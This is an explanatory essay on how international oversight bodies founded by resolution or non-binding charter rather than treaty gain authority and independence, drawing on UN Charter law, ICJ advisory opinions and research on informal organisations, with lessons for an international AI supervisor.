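# International oversight bodies created without a treaty: authority, independence and lessons for AI

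## What these bodies are and how their independence can be judged

An international oversight body checks whether states or firms meet an agreed standard and reports what it finds. Many of the best known rest on a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. States usually sign a treaty and ratify it later, often after a vote in parliament. One such treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, set up its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has a conference of all members, a smaller executive council and a technical staff.

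Some international oversight bodies have no treaty of their own. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights began with a resolution of foreign ministers in 1959, central bank governors set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, and the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on artificial intelligence by resolution in 2025. Some of these bodies have lasted for decades and changed what governments do, while others have lost their funding, access or mandate. They are the obvious precedents for setting up an international AI supervisor without waiting for a treaty.

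### The founding documents and the organisations behind them

A resolution is a formal decision by an organ of an existing organisation, such as the UN General Assembly, so no state has to sign or ratify anything new. *The Resolution-Based International Agency*, a legal study from 1981, presents the resolution as a convenient substitute for cumbersome treaty-making. Opponents can still delay a resolution for decades, however. *The Secretariat Support to the United Nations Treaty Bodies* (Geneva Academy, 2019) traces the post of UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to a 1947 proposal by the French jurist René Cassin. Draft resolutions failed in the General Assembly in 1967 and 1977, and the Assembly created the post only in 1993, 46 years after Cassin's proposal and once the Cold War had ended.

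A non-binding charter sets out a body's aims, members, committees and voting rules, as a constitution does, but the members do not intend it to be legally binding. The Financial Stability Board (2012), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has a 24-article charter that "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations" (Article 23).

A body may have a parent organisation, meaning the organisation whose organ created it. It may also have a host organisation, which provides offices, staff contracts or money, whether or not it created the body. The Financial Stability Board has its offices at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, a bank for central banks, and gets most of its money from it. The bank is the board's host but not its parent, because no organ of the bank founded the board.

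The secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare meetings, draft reports and carry out decisions. It is often the only part of a body that works all year. The Geneva Academy notes that the UN committees that monitor human rights treaties consist of unpaid, part-time experts who meet for a few weeks a year. Full-time staff keep the system running between meetings.

### Two families

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) offers the most useful vocabulary for telling these bodies apart. It defines international delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to decide or act. The decisions need not be binding. When a body passes some of the authority it has received to a new body, Bradley and Kelley call this redelegation.

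Bodies in the first family are created by redelegation. States conclude a treaty that creates an organisation, and an organ of that organisation creates the oversight body. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in this way in 1988. Such a body has no treaty of its own, but its parent organisation does, and the body can use the parent's staff rules, budget and legal standing. It also ranks below its parent's constitution. In the UN's internal legal order, for example, the UN Charter ranks first and General Assembly resolutions second.

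Bodies in the second family have no parent. Officials or heads of government agree to create them. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven gave the Financial Stability Forum its first mandate in February 1999. The leaders of the Group of Twenty broadened that mandate in April 2009 and renamed the body the Financial Stability Board, then endorsed its charter that September. None of these steps involved a treaty. The founders also had little collective authority to pass on, since, according to Bradley and Kelley, summits of this type involve "at most a minimal delegation". To get anything done, the board depends on its member ministries, central banks and regulators using the powers they already hold at home.

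"Without treaty basis" has two meanings. For a body created by a parent organisation, it means that nobody negotiated a treaty for that particular body, and the legal question is how far the parent's powers extend. For bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, it means that no treaty supports their decisions. Incorporating such a body does not give its decisions a treaty basis. In January 2013 the board's members adopted its *Articles of Association* (2013), which established it as an association, but its policy decisions remained non-binding. Any member may also recuse itself at any time from a decision that does not fit its own legal or policy framework.

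### Authority, independence and credibility

People may call an oversight body "strong" because it has authority, independence or credibility. Authority is the degree to which those it supervises act on what it says. Independence is freedom from interference by those with a stake in its findings. Credibility is the degree to which outsiders believe its findings are competent and impartial.

A body can have authority without much independence, or the reverse. The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force under its charter, yet governments inside and outside its membership have widely adopted its standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. The committee therefore has a great deal of authority, but it has little independence from banking supervisors because they are its members. The UN Committee against Torture has more independence,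 since its members are independent experts, but less authority. In May 2006 it called on the United States to close the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, which drew wide attention, but the facility stayed open.

A body can be independent and still lack credibility. Experts who are protected from government pressure will still fail to convince if they lack the skill to test what they are judging. A competent body may also lose its reputation because it looks dependent, even if nobody has ever tried to influence it.

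An assessment of independence must also specify whom the body is independent from. Bradley and Kelley observe that a body can be more independent of one state than of another. Their example is the World Bank, over which the United States has strong controls and other countries weak ones. Independence from firms matters as well as independence from governments. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, score national regulators separately on their independence from politicians and from the regulated industry. Scholars of international organisations were late to measure independence. Haftel and Thompson (2006), in *The Independence of International Organizations*, complained that their field took some independence for granted without defining or measuring it.

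### Five questions to put to any body

The questions below draw on two existing checklists. Bradley and Kelley list what raises or lowers an international body's independence: oversight, procedure, funding, permanence and the precision of its mandate. Gilardi built an index for national regulators, modelled on research on central banks.

| Question | An answer that protects the body | An answer that exposes it |
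|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes its members and chief official? | Several parties jointly, for one long term, with dismissal only for stated cause | One government, or the supervised themselves, for short renewable terms |
| Who pays? | Payers who cannot cut it off: a fixed share of a larger budget, or money paid in advance | Donors who give voluntarily and attach conditions |
| Who employs the staff? | The body itself, on long contracts | Governments or firms that lend officials and take them back |
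| Who controls its access to information and its right to publish? | The body, which can demand documents, visit sites and release its findings | Those under review, who choose what to submit and must approve the report |
| Who can end or change its mandate? | A broad majority, which has to act on purpose | Any single member that can block a renewal |

The terms of an official's tenure matter as much as who appoints them. An official who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Gilardi's index therefore covers the length of the term, renewal, dismissal and whether the official may hold another public office. By these criteria, the Financial Stability Board's independence is weakly protected. Its members choose one of their own representatives, usually a serving national official, as chair for a three-year term that can be renewed once. The chair owes a duty "entirely"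 to the board while acting for it, but keeps a job at home. The secretary general serves a renewable five-year term and takes instructions from the chair. The charter contains no rule on dismissal.

States most readily put pressure on these bodies through money. Even compulsory dues give incomplete protection. Bradley and Kelley recount that the United States refused in the 1990s to pay what it owed the UN until the organisation reformed. Voluntary contributions give less protection, because a state may offer them on condition that the secretariat hires its nationals. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, explains that the secretariat may accept because refusing could mean losing a project it regards as crucial. To avoid this kind of pressure, Iran and the United States set money aside in advance for the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, so that neither could threaten its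 funding later. Gilardi's index treats fees from supervised firms as protection because they free a regulator from the government's budget, but they could just as well leave it dependent on the industry.

Nearly all intergovernmental organisations forbid their officials to seek or take instructions from individual member states. The League of Nations wrote this rule into its staff regulations in 1922, and in the UN Charter the member states also promised not to try to influence the staff. Tavadian, who worked for the UN and then for NATO, found that some organisations forbid other practices as a threat to independence, while others use them routinely. The most important of these practices is secondment, the loan of an official who remains employed by a government or firm. An organisation that relies on lent staff cannot easily refuse them, and the lent official has a career to return to.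 The Financial Stability Board's charter allows members to second staff, but it also calls for an adequate proportion of open-ended contracts, with the stated aim of preserving institutional memory.

Neither checklist treats access to information and publication as separate items, though they may matter most for a supervisor that can only report. Monitoring powers range from voluntary reporting by states to compulsory on-site inspections, and some bodies can share information but not declare that a state has broken the rules. Under the Landmines Convention, a majority of the states present and voting can send a fact-finding mission, and the state concerned must, within limits, open its installations. By contrast, the Financial Stability Board's plenary, which includes the members under review, adopts its reports by consensus.

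Bradley and Kelley note that states can leave a stand-alone arrangement more easily than one embedded in a wider membership. The United States, for example, quit the dispute-settlement protocol of the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations in 2005 without leaving anything else. This favours the first family, whose bodies come with membership of the parent, but a vote in the parent's governing organ can threaten their mandates. A unanimity rule protects a body with a permanent mandate, because one friendly member can stop its abolition, but endangers a body whose mandate expires, because one hostile member can block renewal.

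Bradley and Kelley treat a loosely worded mandate as a source of independence because it leaves the body room to interpret its task. But they add that precise wording can sometimes increase a body's power, for instance by making its mandate exclusive.

### Rules on paper and conduct in practice

Good answers to all five questions would establish formal independence, which is protection written into the founding rules. Independence in practice also depends heavily on habits, personalities and how badly anyone wants to interfere, because no founding text can foresee every situation. For example, the League of Nations' first secretary-general, Eric Drummond, built an international secretariat with few legal instruments to help him. The ban on outside instructions dated from his time, but it did not stop the secretariat's independence from eroding under his successor, Joseph Avenol.

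Independence in practice is difficult to measure. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used the appointment of chief executives as a proxy for the actual independence of Western European regulators. Maggetti scored 16 European regulators of finance, competition and telecoms on several signs of political influence, including how often people moved between the agency and politics, and how far politicians shaped the budget. Gilardi and Maggetti compared these scores with formal independence and found only a weak positive relationship. The slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounted for about 5% of the variation. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less so.

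With 16 cases and an error that wide, the data fit a strong link between formal rules and independence in practice about as well as no link, so they don't show that rules are useless. These were also national agencies, surrounded by courts and legislatures that international bodies mostly lack. The finding does show that a body's independence can't be judged from its charter alone. Gilardi and Maggetti also report signs that older agencies have more independence in practice, which would put any new supervisor at a disadvantage.

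### Three views of what decides the outcome

Oversight bodies founded by treaty can still run short of money, which counts against the view that the founding instrument decides how independent a body is. On that view, bodies without a treaty should be weaker and shorter-lived, because a treaty creates legal duties that outlast a change of government and is harder for states to abandon or rewrite. A treaty can also secure immunity from lawsuits, which *Extending Autonomy* (2021), a conference paper, treats as a form of autonomy in its own right. But in May 2019 the High Commissioner for Human Rights warned that six of the ten UN human rights treaty bodies would very likely lose their autumn sessions for lack of money. At least five of the six were founded by treaty, since only one of the ten was created by a resolution. Those treaties oblige the UN Secretary-General to provide staff and facilities,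 but a budget committee of the General Assembly controls the funds. The UN seems to have found a way through that year, without a lasting solution.

That episode fits the view that a body's design determines how well it works, regardless of the legal instrument that founded it. On this view, the five answers matter most, and a well-designed body founded by resolution should outperform a badly designed one founded by treaty. The 16 regulators, however, are a reason not to expect too much of formal design.

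Others hold that the interests of powerful states and markets decide whether a supervisor is obeyed and how long it lasts, whatever its design. The same rule may burden one state heavily and another not at all. Bradley and Kelley note that the Dominican Republic and Iran can accept the same nuclear restrictions from the International Atomic Energy Agency, but only Iran gives up something it might have wanted. On this view, states will obey a supervisor where they have little reason to cheat or where investors punish those who do, and the supervisor will last until a powerful member turns against it.

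The last two views are hard to separate because interests shape designs. Gilardi found that European regulators of utilities had more formal independence than regulators of food safety or the environment. His explanation was that governments opening up old monopolies had to convince private investors that the rules would be fair. If such a regulator does well, the reason could be its design or the government's need for investment. The informative cases are those in which only one factor changes, such as when a powerful member changes its mind but the body's rules stay the same.

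## What a resolution can legally create, and who can undo it

The legal case for creating an oversight body by resolution rests on the United Nations Charter, a treaty that nearly every state has joined. The Charter names six principal organs, including the General Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, and the Security Council, which has fifteen members. Article 7 also provides for "such subsidiary organs as may be found necessary". Article 22 allows the Assembly to establish those it "deems necessary for the performance of its functions", and Article 29 gives the Council the same power in the same words. The Assembly and the Council therefore each decide for themselves whether a new body is necessary.

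The Assembly can also normally create a subsidiary organ by a simple majority of those voting. Article 18 requires a two-thirds majority for certain important questions, such as the budget and recommendations on peace and security, but creating a subsidiary organ is not on the list. Amending the Charter is far harder, because it takes two-thirds of all members in the Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). States have amended only four articles, mostly to enlarge the UN's councils.

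Governments have founded substantial institutions by resolution, including the UN Environment Programme, which the General Assembly created in December 1972. According to the notes to a United Nations University book from the early 1990s, the resolution set up a governing council, a secretariat and a fund but never explicitly established the programme itself, evidently because governments were reluctant to create new institutions. Bodies created by resolution can found others, which *The Legal Form and Status of Informal International Public Policy Making Bodies* (Wessel and Berman, 2010) calls "third-level" bodies. Its examples include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has the Environment Programme as one of its two parent organizations.

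### Implied powers

A new body may need powers that the Charter does not mention. The usual authority for such powers is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion, which is an answer to a legal question rather than a judgment between two states. After what it called a series of tragic events involving UN agents, the Assembly had asked whether the UN itself could claim compensation from a state responsible for injuring one of them.

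The Charter did not settle the matter, so the judges reasoned from the UN's tasks. States had given the organisation work that it could not do effectively if fifty-eight or more foreign ministries had to act together each time. They concluded that the UN must therefore have those powers that belong to it "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". Lawyers call these implied powers. An earlier world court had applied the same principle to the International Labour Organization in 1926. The judges limited these powers by tying the UN's rights to its purposes and functions, whereas a state has every right that international law recognises.

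The judges also reasoned that the UN had to be able to protect its agents itself, because relying on his own government for protection might compromise an agent's independence, contrary to Article 100 of the Charter. They used "agent" broadly, to mean anyone through whom the UN acts, whether paid or unpaid, permanent or temporary. On that reading, the part-time experts who sit on UN oversight committees are agents too.

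### A tribunal that could bind its creator

In 1949 the UN General Assembly adopted a statute creating an Administrative Tribunal to hear complaints from UN staff about their contracts. Four years later the Secretary-General asked the Assembly for $179,420 to pay the Tribunal's awards in eleven cases. Some governments thought the Assembly could refuse, so the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had that right. In *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), the Court held by nine votes to three that it did not.

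The majority first concluded that the Tribunal the Assembly had created was an independent court. Its statute used court terms such as "tribunal" and "judgment", and made the judgments final and without appeal. The Tribunal settled disputes about its own competence and could order the Secretary-General to rescind a decision. The Assembly could dismiss a Tribunal member only if all the other members agreed that he was unsuited for further service. By contrast, a Joint Appeals Board under the same staff rules could only give advice.

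The rest of the reasoning relied largely on the ordinary legal principle that a final judgment binds the parties to the case. The employer in a UN staff contract is the UN as a whole, represented by the Secretary-General, so a judgment against the employer binds the whole organisation, including the Assembly.

No article of the Charter mentions such a court, so the judges relied on implied powers to find that the Assembly could create one. National courts could not help UN staff, because the UN is immune from their jurisdiction. The judges thought that leaving staff with no remedy would hardly be consistent with the Charter's aim of promoting freedom and justice, and they considered a tribunal essential to the efficient working of the Secretariat. They concluded that the Assembly could establish it under Articles 7 and 22, together with its power under Article 101 to make staff regulations.

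Some of the governments that wanted to withhold payment accepted this much, but argued that an implied power extends only as far as is absolutely essential, and that a tribunal could do its job without final judgments. The judges replied that the choice belonged to the Assembly alone, which had decided to make judgments final after long deliberation. Another argument relied on Article 17, under which the Assembly approves the budget. The judges answered that part of any budget pays for obligations the UN has already incurred, which the Assembly had "no alternative but to honour".

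The objection with the widest implications was that a subordinate body can never bind the body that created it. The judges replied that national legislatures commonly create courts whose decisions bind the legislature. They also denied that the Assembly had delegated any of its own functions. The Charter gives the Assembly no judicial functions to delegate, and it had instead used its power to regulate staff relations. Whether a body can bind its parent therefore depends on what the parent meant to create and which functions it gave the body, not on whether the body is called "subsidiary".

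### What the Assembly kept

The International Court of Justice also found that the Assembly could still abolish the Tribunal by repealing the statute, amend the statute, provide for review of future decisions and rewrite the staff regulations. It could not review judgments the Tribunal had already delivered, because the statute did not provide for it. Even in future cases, the judges thought the Assembly could hardly act as the reviewing court itself, particularly as the UN was a party to every dispute.

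The Assembly has used these powers. In December 1953, on the same day it put its questions to the Court, it amended the statute to limit compensation in place of reinstatement to two years' net base salary in all but exceptional cases. It later created a committee that could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a Tribunal judgment, and according to the United Nations University notes, the Court upheld this arrangement in 1973. The Assembly abolished the Tribunal at the end of 2009, after setting up a two-tier system of staff courts to replace it.

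A body founded by resolution can thus make independent decisions even though its parent can abolish it. The parent can bind itself to accept those decisions for as long as the founding text stands. If it then objects to a decision, it has to change the text publicly, and the change applies only to future decisions. The body has this protection only if the drafters write it in. The Tribunal owed its independence to particular clauses on finality, competence and dismissal, so the 1954 opinion offers little support for the independence of a panel whose founding resolution lacks such clauses.

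The opinion also concerned a court that issued final judgments. Most oversight bodies instead produce findings and recommendations, which their parent bodies are usually free to ignore. For a supervisor that can only report, the nearest equivalent to a final judgment would be a clause allowing it to publish without its parent's approval.

### What a resolution cannot supply

The Tribunal's awards bound the UN, not its member states. An oversight body needs authority over states and firms, which the Assembly has much less power to grant. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the United Nations Charter, the Assembly may discuss matters, commission studies and make recommendations. Article 2(7) adds that the Charter does not authorise the UN to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly can ask a government to report to a new body but normally cannot require it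 to do so. It has even less power over states outside the UN, and any parent organisation has the same limitation with its non-members.

For the same reason, the Assembly cannot grant a right to enter premises. It could set up an AI inspectorate with expert staff and a permanent mandate, but the inspectors would still need the consent of the government concerned, or a national law, to enter a data centre.

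Money is a partial exception. Article 17 requires members to pay the share of the UN's expenses that the Assembly assigns them, and under Article 19 a member whose arrears reach two full years' contributions can lose its vote. A body in the UN's regular budget is therefore funded by compulsory dues. But it has no income of its own, and the Assembly must approve each budget by a two-thirds majority, so just over a third of those voting can block it.

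Many bodies get little money from the UN's regular budget in any case. In 1990 the UN Environment Programme received about $4.8 million from it, according to the United Nations University notes. Another $52.3 million came from contributions to the programme's Environment Fund, and about $24 million from trust funds and counterpart contributions. The regular budget therefore supplied about 6% of the total. Contributions to the Environment Fund had risen throughout the 1980s before inflation, but in most years they fell after inflation, and a large increase in 1990 only returned them to their 1980 value in real terms.

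### When the Security Council can give orders

The Security Council can impose duties that the Assembly cannot. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out its decisions. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace under Article 39, it can order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade or communications. It can also set up a subsidiary body and order states to cooperate with it. Wessel and Berman cite the Council's sanctions committee on Al-Qaeda and the Taliban, which can list individuals as terrorist suspects. States must comply because they ratified the Charter, so these duties still rest on a treaty.

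A binding Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could block a Council inspectorate for AI. If a body's mandate has an end date, a single veto can also close the body by blocking its renewal, as Russia did in 2024 with the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea.

It is also uncertain whether the Council may set general rules for a whole field of activity. The drafters of the Charter evidently had particular incidents in mind, such as an invasion. The United Nations University notes present it as only arguable that the Council could declare a practice, such as nuclear testing, a threat to the peace and forbid it to all states. In January 1992, at a summit of heads of state and government, the Council declared that economic, humanitarian and ecological instability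 could threaten peace and security. A Council body with authority over an entire technology would depend on the Council having the power to set general rules.

### What protects the staff

Staff assigned to UN organs are part of the UN Secretariat under Article 101 of the Charter. A new subsidiary organ with such staff therefore gets the protection of Article 100 without having to negotiate for it. That article bans officials from taking outside instructions and commits member states not to influence them. The staff regulations are also part of each official's contract, and while the Administrative Tribunal existed, they gave officials the right to bring cases there. An official who lost a post because a government had complained could therefore go to a court whose awards the General Assembly had to pay.

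Officials and their organisation also need immunity, which shields them from lawsuits and prosecution in national courts. Article 105 of the UN Charter grants the UN and its officials the immunities necessary for their work. *The Legal Environment*, a legal survey from the 1980s, finds that the status of international organisations comes overwhelmingly from treaties. These may be an organisation's constitution, a general convention on immunities or a headquarters agreement with the country where it has its offices. It is much less certain whether an organisation has any immunity without a treaty. A body founded by resolution therefore does best to rely on the treaties of its parent or host.

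National courts can narrow the immunity those treaties grant. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, in Rome, had a headquarters agreement granting it unqualified immunity from jurisdiction. In 1982 Italy's Court of Cassation nevertheless ruled that a lease for the organisation's offices was a commercial transaction outside that immunity. The organisation's governing bodies protested, and Italy's representative replied that the court would keep to its doctrine.

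Some states also give their own nationals less protection than they give other officials. A 1974 British order, for example, denied the head of a UN agency diplomatic privileges if they were a British citizen or permanent resident. In 1980 the heads of the UN organisations protested that such practices discriminated by nationality and contradicted the idea of an independent international civil service, though they conceded that the cases were few. The practice weakens officials' protection against their own governments, and the judges in *Reparation for Injuries* had singled out dependence on one's own government as a danger.

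### Bodies with no parent

A network of national regulators has no parent organisation whose constitution and staff tribunal it can use. Wessel and Berman explain that such networks usually rest on non-binding memoranda or terms of reference, because regulators traditionally lack the capacity to conclude treaties for their states. They add in a footnote that international law does not forbid regulators from doing so, since each state decides who may represent it. An international organisation in the traditional sense has states as members, a founding treaty and a will distinct from that of its members. The networks lack these features, so on the traditional view they have no legal personality and cannot hold rights and duties under international law.

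The members may prefer a body that cannot bind them. A European Commission official on the steering committee of the Global Harmonization Task Force, a network for medical-device regulation, told Wessel and Berman that the political level would never let "little me" reach binding agreements on its behalf.

Such networks need staff and offices. The Basel Committee relies on the Bank for International Settlements, while the Global Harmonization Task Force rotated its secretariat among regions. In 2010 the secretariat of the International Conference on Harmonization, which sets common requirements for the approval of new medicines, was housed in the international federation of pharmaceutical manufacturers. Nothing in Wessel and Berman's account suggests that the industry abused this position, but relying on the drug industry to employ its staff left the Conference about as exposed to industry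 influence as such a body could be.

A network can instead incorporate under the law of the country where it has its offices, as the Financial Stability Board did in Switzerland. An association or foundation can sign contracts, hold a bank account and employ people, and its members need no treaty to set it up. But it is then subject to the host country's law, which the host's parliament can change, and it has no immunity from the host's courts unless the host grants it.

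### Is a resolution too easy to undo?

A later resolution can abolish a supervisor that was founded by resolution, as *Effect of Awards* confirms. This is the standard objection to founding one that way. But abolition requires a majority, so a single hostile government cannot close an Assembly body, whereas it can usually withdraw from a treaty on its own. The Administrative Tribunal lasted sixty years, and the UN Environment Programme has lasted more than fifty. Two long-lived bodies are weak evidence of how long such bodies last on average, but they show that a power to abolish can go unused for decades.

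The power to abolish a body is also different from control over its daily work. Wessel and Berman cite the legal scholar Martini's argument that states lose influence when an organisation rather than a treaty conference creates a new body, because the parent organisation may take over the appointment of the body's head and the secretariat plays a larger part. Wessel and Berman are more cautious, noting that state representatives sit in almost every organ of these bodies except the secretariat. This keeps many of the bodies dependent on governments, although some have gained autonomy where scientific expertise matters a great deal.

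Treaties offer less security than the objection assumes. The League of Nations had a treaty, but by 1946 its members were winding it up. That year its Assembly rejected awards by the League's own staff tribunal, though the International Court of Justice declined to treat this as a precedent. States can also withhold money from a treaty body. The United Nations University notes reported in the early 1990s that states' financial discipline towards the human rights treaty committees "left much to be desired", almost thirty years before the funding crisis of 2019. A single state can also block a treaty body from within. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States refused to agree to new members.

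A treaty can add duties, such as reporting or admitting inspectors, that bind states for as long as they remain in it. A government that wants to be free of those duties has to leave openly or break the law. If a supervisor was founded by an Assembly resolution, a government that no longer wants it can refuse its visits and stop making voluntary contributions without breaking any legal obligation, so it rarely needs to seek the body's abolition. This lack of binding duties is a more serious weakness than revocability, but founders can fix it later, as the American states did when they gave the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights a basis in a treaty some years after its creation.

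## What theory and counts of international organisations say about informal bodies

A government's attitude to a supervisor depends partly on why it helped create it. Political scientists usually study this with principal-agent theory, which economists developed to describe owners and managers. A principal gives an agent a task but cannot fully observe how the agent does it. In international politics, the principals are states, and the agent may be a secretariat, a court or a panel of experts.

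States have several reasons to delegate to international bodies. A permanent staff builds up expertise and saves each government from collecting the same information separately. Staff who answer to no single government can also report on who is keeping a promise, which governments cannot do credibly about themselves. A government that expects to be tempted to break a rule later can make its promise more believable by letting someone else judge whether it has broken the rule. Neutral reporting and believable promises both require the body to have some independence.

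An independent agent may expand its budget, stretch its mandate or pursue policies that its member states dislike, which theorists call agency slack. States limit it by demanding reports and by keeping some control over the agent's appointments, budget and mandate. These controls also expose a supervisor to pressure from the governments it reviews.

### Organisations without an agent

States can also avoid slack by having no agent at all. In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of three or more states that meets repeatedly and has explicit shared expectations, but no treaty and no secretariat. "High-level" means that attendees, such as ministers and central bank governors, can make political commitments for their states. Members usually share the administration. In the Group of Twenty, for example,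 the chair rotates and provides a temporary secretariat.

Vabulas and Snidal argue that this design prevents the organisation from acting independently. One of their examples is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. It has no headquarters or legal status, and governments decide case by case whether to join an exercise. They support it partly because no central body makes judgements on their behalf. Membership has since grown sevenfold.

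Vabulas and Snidal explain the choice between formal and informal organisations by the problem states want to solve. Roger (2016), in *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, sets out this school's predictions. States should prefer an informal organisation when the future is uncertain and they may need to change course, when a crisis calls for speed, or when they want close control of sensitive information. They should prefer a formal one when many states or issues are involved, or when members are tempted to cheat, because a more autonomous organisation can provide credible information about what members are doing and may even be able to punish those that cheat.

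Oversight is mostly needed where members are tempted to cheat, so on this theory it calls for a formal organisation. States that choose an informal one anyway may be trying to avoid independent checks. But in Vabulas and Snidal's argument, independence is ruled out mainly by the lack of a secretariat, not the lack of a treaty. Founders who hire permanent staff without a treaty still create an agent, and they can give its staff long contracts and the right to publish.

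### Regulators, politicians and international officials

Roger thinks the problem to be solved explains only part of the choice between a treaty and an informal body. He looks first at who within each state leads the negotiations. Independent agencies, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission, tend to prefer informal bodies because a treaty would bring legislators, diplomats and lawyers into their affairs. Elected politicians lean towards treaties, which look prestigious at home and bind their successors. But they settle for an informal body when too many domestic opponents could block ratification.

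The governments then bargain, and if they disagree, the more powerful side is likely to prevail. Central banks and regulators dominated international banking policy when they founded the Basel Committee, and they agreed on informality, so power mattered little to its form. Power mattered more in trade, where European governments may have wanted a formal organisation after the Second World War. Domestic opposition led American policymakers to build up the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade instead, and the Europeans had to accept this.

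Roger tested this account on 90 organisations that 25 mostly rich democracies founded between 1950 and 2005. Using lists of the negotiators, he scored each delegate +1 if they came from an independent agency and −1 if they did not. He averaged the scores within each delegation and weighted each average by the state's share of the founders' combined GDP. If one of two founders has three-quarters of the combined GDP and sends only central bankers, while the other sends only foreign ministry officials, the organisation's score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A second measure applies the same weights to the number of actors in each state who could veto an agreement.

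An increase of one standard deviation in the agency score raised the estimated probability of an informal organisation by about 20%, and the same increase in domestic constraints raised it by about 13%. Scope for cheating lowered it by about 15%, as the problem-based theory predicts. Uncertainty and urgency made no clear difference. Contrary to the prediction, a need for confidentiality was associated with *formal* organisations, though this result was weaker and lost statistical significance in one alternative version of the model.

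Roger's failure to find an effect of urgency is weak evidence, because he measured urgency crudely, by whether an organisation's work concerned things like emergencies, epidemics or crises. He also built GDP into both of his main measures, so their coefficients cannot separate the influence of powerful states from that of domestic politics. The finding about agencies is more reliable because it rests on records of who took part in the negotiations. It suggests a different motive for informality: national regulators want to protect their own independence from politicians at home. The body they create may then be fairly independent of politicians but still controlled by the regulators it supervises.

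Tana Johnson's *Organizational Progeny* (2014) found that officials of existing international organisations often help to design new ones, and use this position to insulate the new bodies from control by states. This matters most for a body founded by resolution, because its parent organisation already has a secretariat whose officials can help design it. The evidence does not settle who is responsible for the insulation, since governments that are content with an independent body may also be readier to let international officials help design it. Still, Johnson's work gives a reason to expect more independence from bodies with a parent organisation than from the clubs without staff that Vabulas and Snidal describe.

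### What the datasets count

Most statistical research on international organisations uses Correlates of War's *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)*, a dataset of organisations with at least three member states between 1815 and 2014. Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, point out that its rules require a treaty, so it should contain no informal organisations. But they found as many as 30 that its compilers had included by mistake, among them the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Coding such a case takes much judgement, because the agreement was a binding trade deal but governments had not meant it to found an organisation.

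Roger and Rowan have been compiling the missing data on informal organisations. Their 2020 working paper used membership data on 217 of them, and the journal version, *Analyzing international organizations* (Roger and Rowan, 2021), covered 260. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* (Roger and Rowan, 2022) presents membership data for 195 countries and puts informal organisations at one third of the international organisations in operation. Roger and Rowan's totals are much higher than Vabulas and Snidal's, mainly because the two teams treat secretariats differently.

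| Dataset | Founding instrument | Secretariat | Organisations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | Treaty | Required, or other evidence of an organisation | More than 600 between 1815 and 2014 |
| Vabulas and Snidal | No treaty | Not allowed | 149 since 1815 |
| Roger | Non-binding agreement | Allowed | 179 active in 2005 |
| Roger and Rowan | Non-binding agreement | Allowed | 260 |

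Whether the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering counts as an informal organisation depends on the definition. Its terms of reference describe it as a voluntary body whose authority does not come from a treaty. Roger treats it as a striking example of an informal organisation. Vabulas and Snidal leave it out because it has a secretariat. They also leave out networks of lower-level officials who deal with technical questions and cannot make broad political commitments.

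These exclusions affect what informal organisations appear to be for. In Vabulas and Snidal's data, 32% of informal organisations deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal ones, and they conclude that states turn to informality for their most sensitive business. Roger's result on confidentiality suggests the opposite. This may be partly because Roger kept organisations with secretariats and limited his sample to those founded by 25 countries. Removing technical networks and organisations with permanent staff leaves a sample with a larger share of summits and security clubs.

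All the counts show rapid growth. Roger found 31 active informal organisations in 1975 and 179 in 2005. Manulak and Snidal, who use the stricter definition in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, found that the number rose from 27 in 1990 to over 140, while formal organisations rose only from 320 to 340. According to Roger, states kept founding organisations at roughly the same overall rate, but more of them were informal. It is therefore no longer unusual for governments to found a body without a treaty.

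Findings about treaty organisations may not apply to these newer, informal ones. Roger and Rowan reran three well-known studies that had drawn general conclusions from the Correlates of War data, this time including informal organisations. One of the studies examined whether states adopt the human rights practices of their fellow members. The effects differed between formal and informal organisations, and some of the differences conflicted with existing theories.

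### How long informal organisations last

If informal organisations were easy to abandon, many of them should have disappeared. Vabulas and Snidal traced what had become of their 149 by 2017:

| Fate | Number |
|---|---|
| Still informal, with no secretariat | 94 |
| Gained a permanent secretariat but no treaty | 21 |
| Gained a treaty but no secretariat | 4 |
| Gained both | 11 |
| Died without replacement | 19 |

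Only 13% of the informal bodies had ceased to exist. Those that changed were about twice as likely to acquire a secretariat (32 cases) as a treaty (15), so states that want more from an informal body often give it staff without changing its legal basis. Acquiring both took more than twenty years on average. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal organisation that became informal.

For comparison, Vabulas and Snidal cite work by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, in which 178 of 528 formal organisations, or 34%, had died. Her sample excludes informal organisations. The comparison also favours informal organisations, as Vabulas and Snidal partly acknowledge, because most are young and have had less time to fail. The 94 that remained purely informal were on average 19 years old. A fairer test would compare the share of each type that survived its first twenty years.

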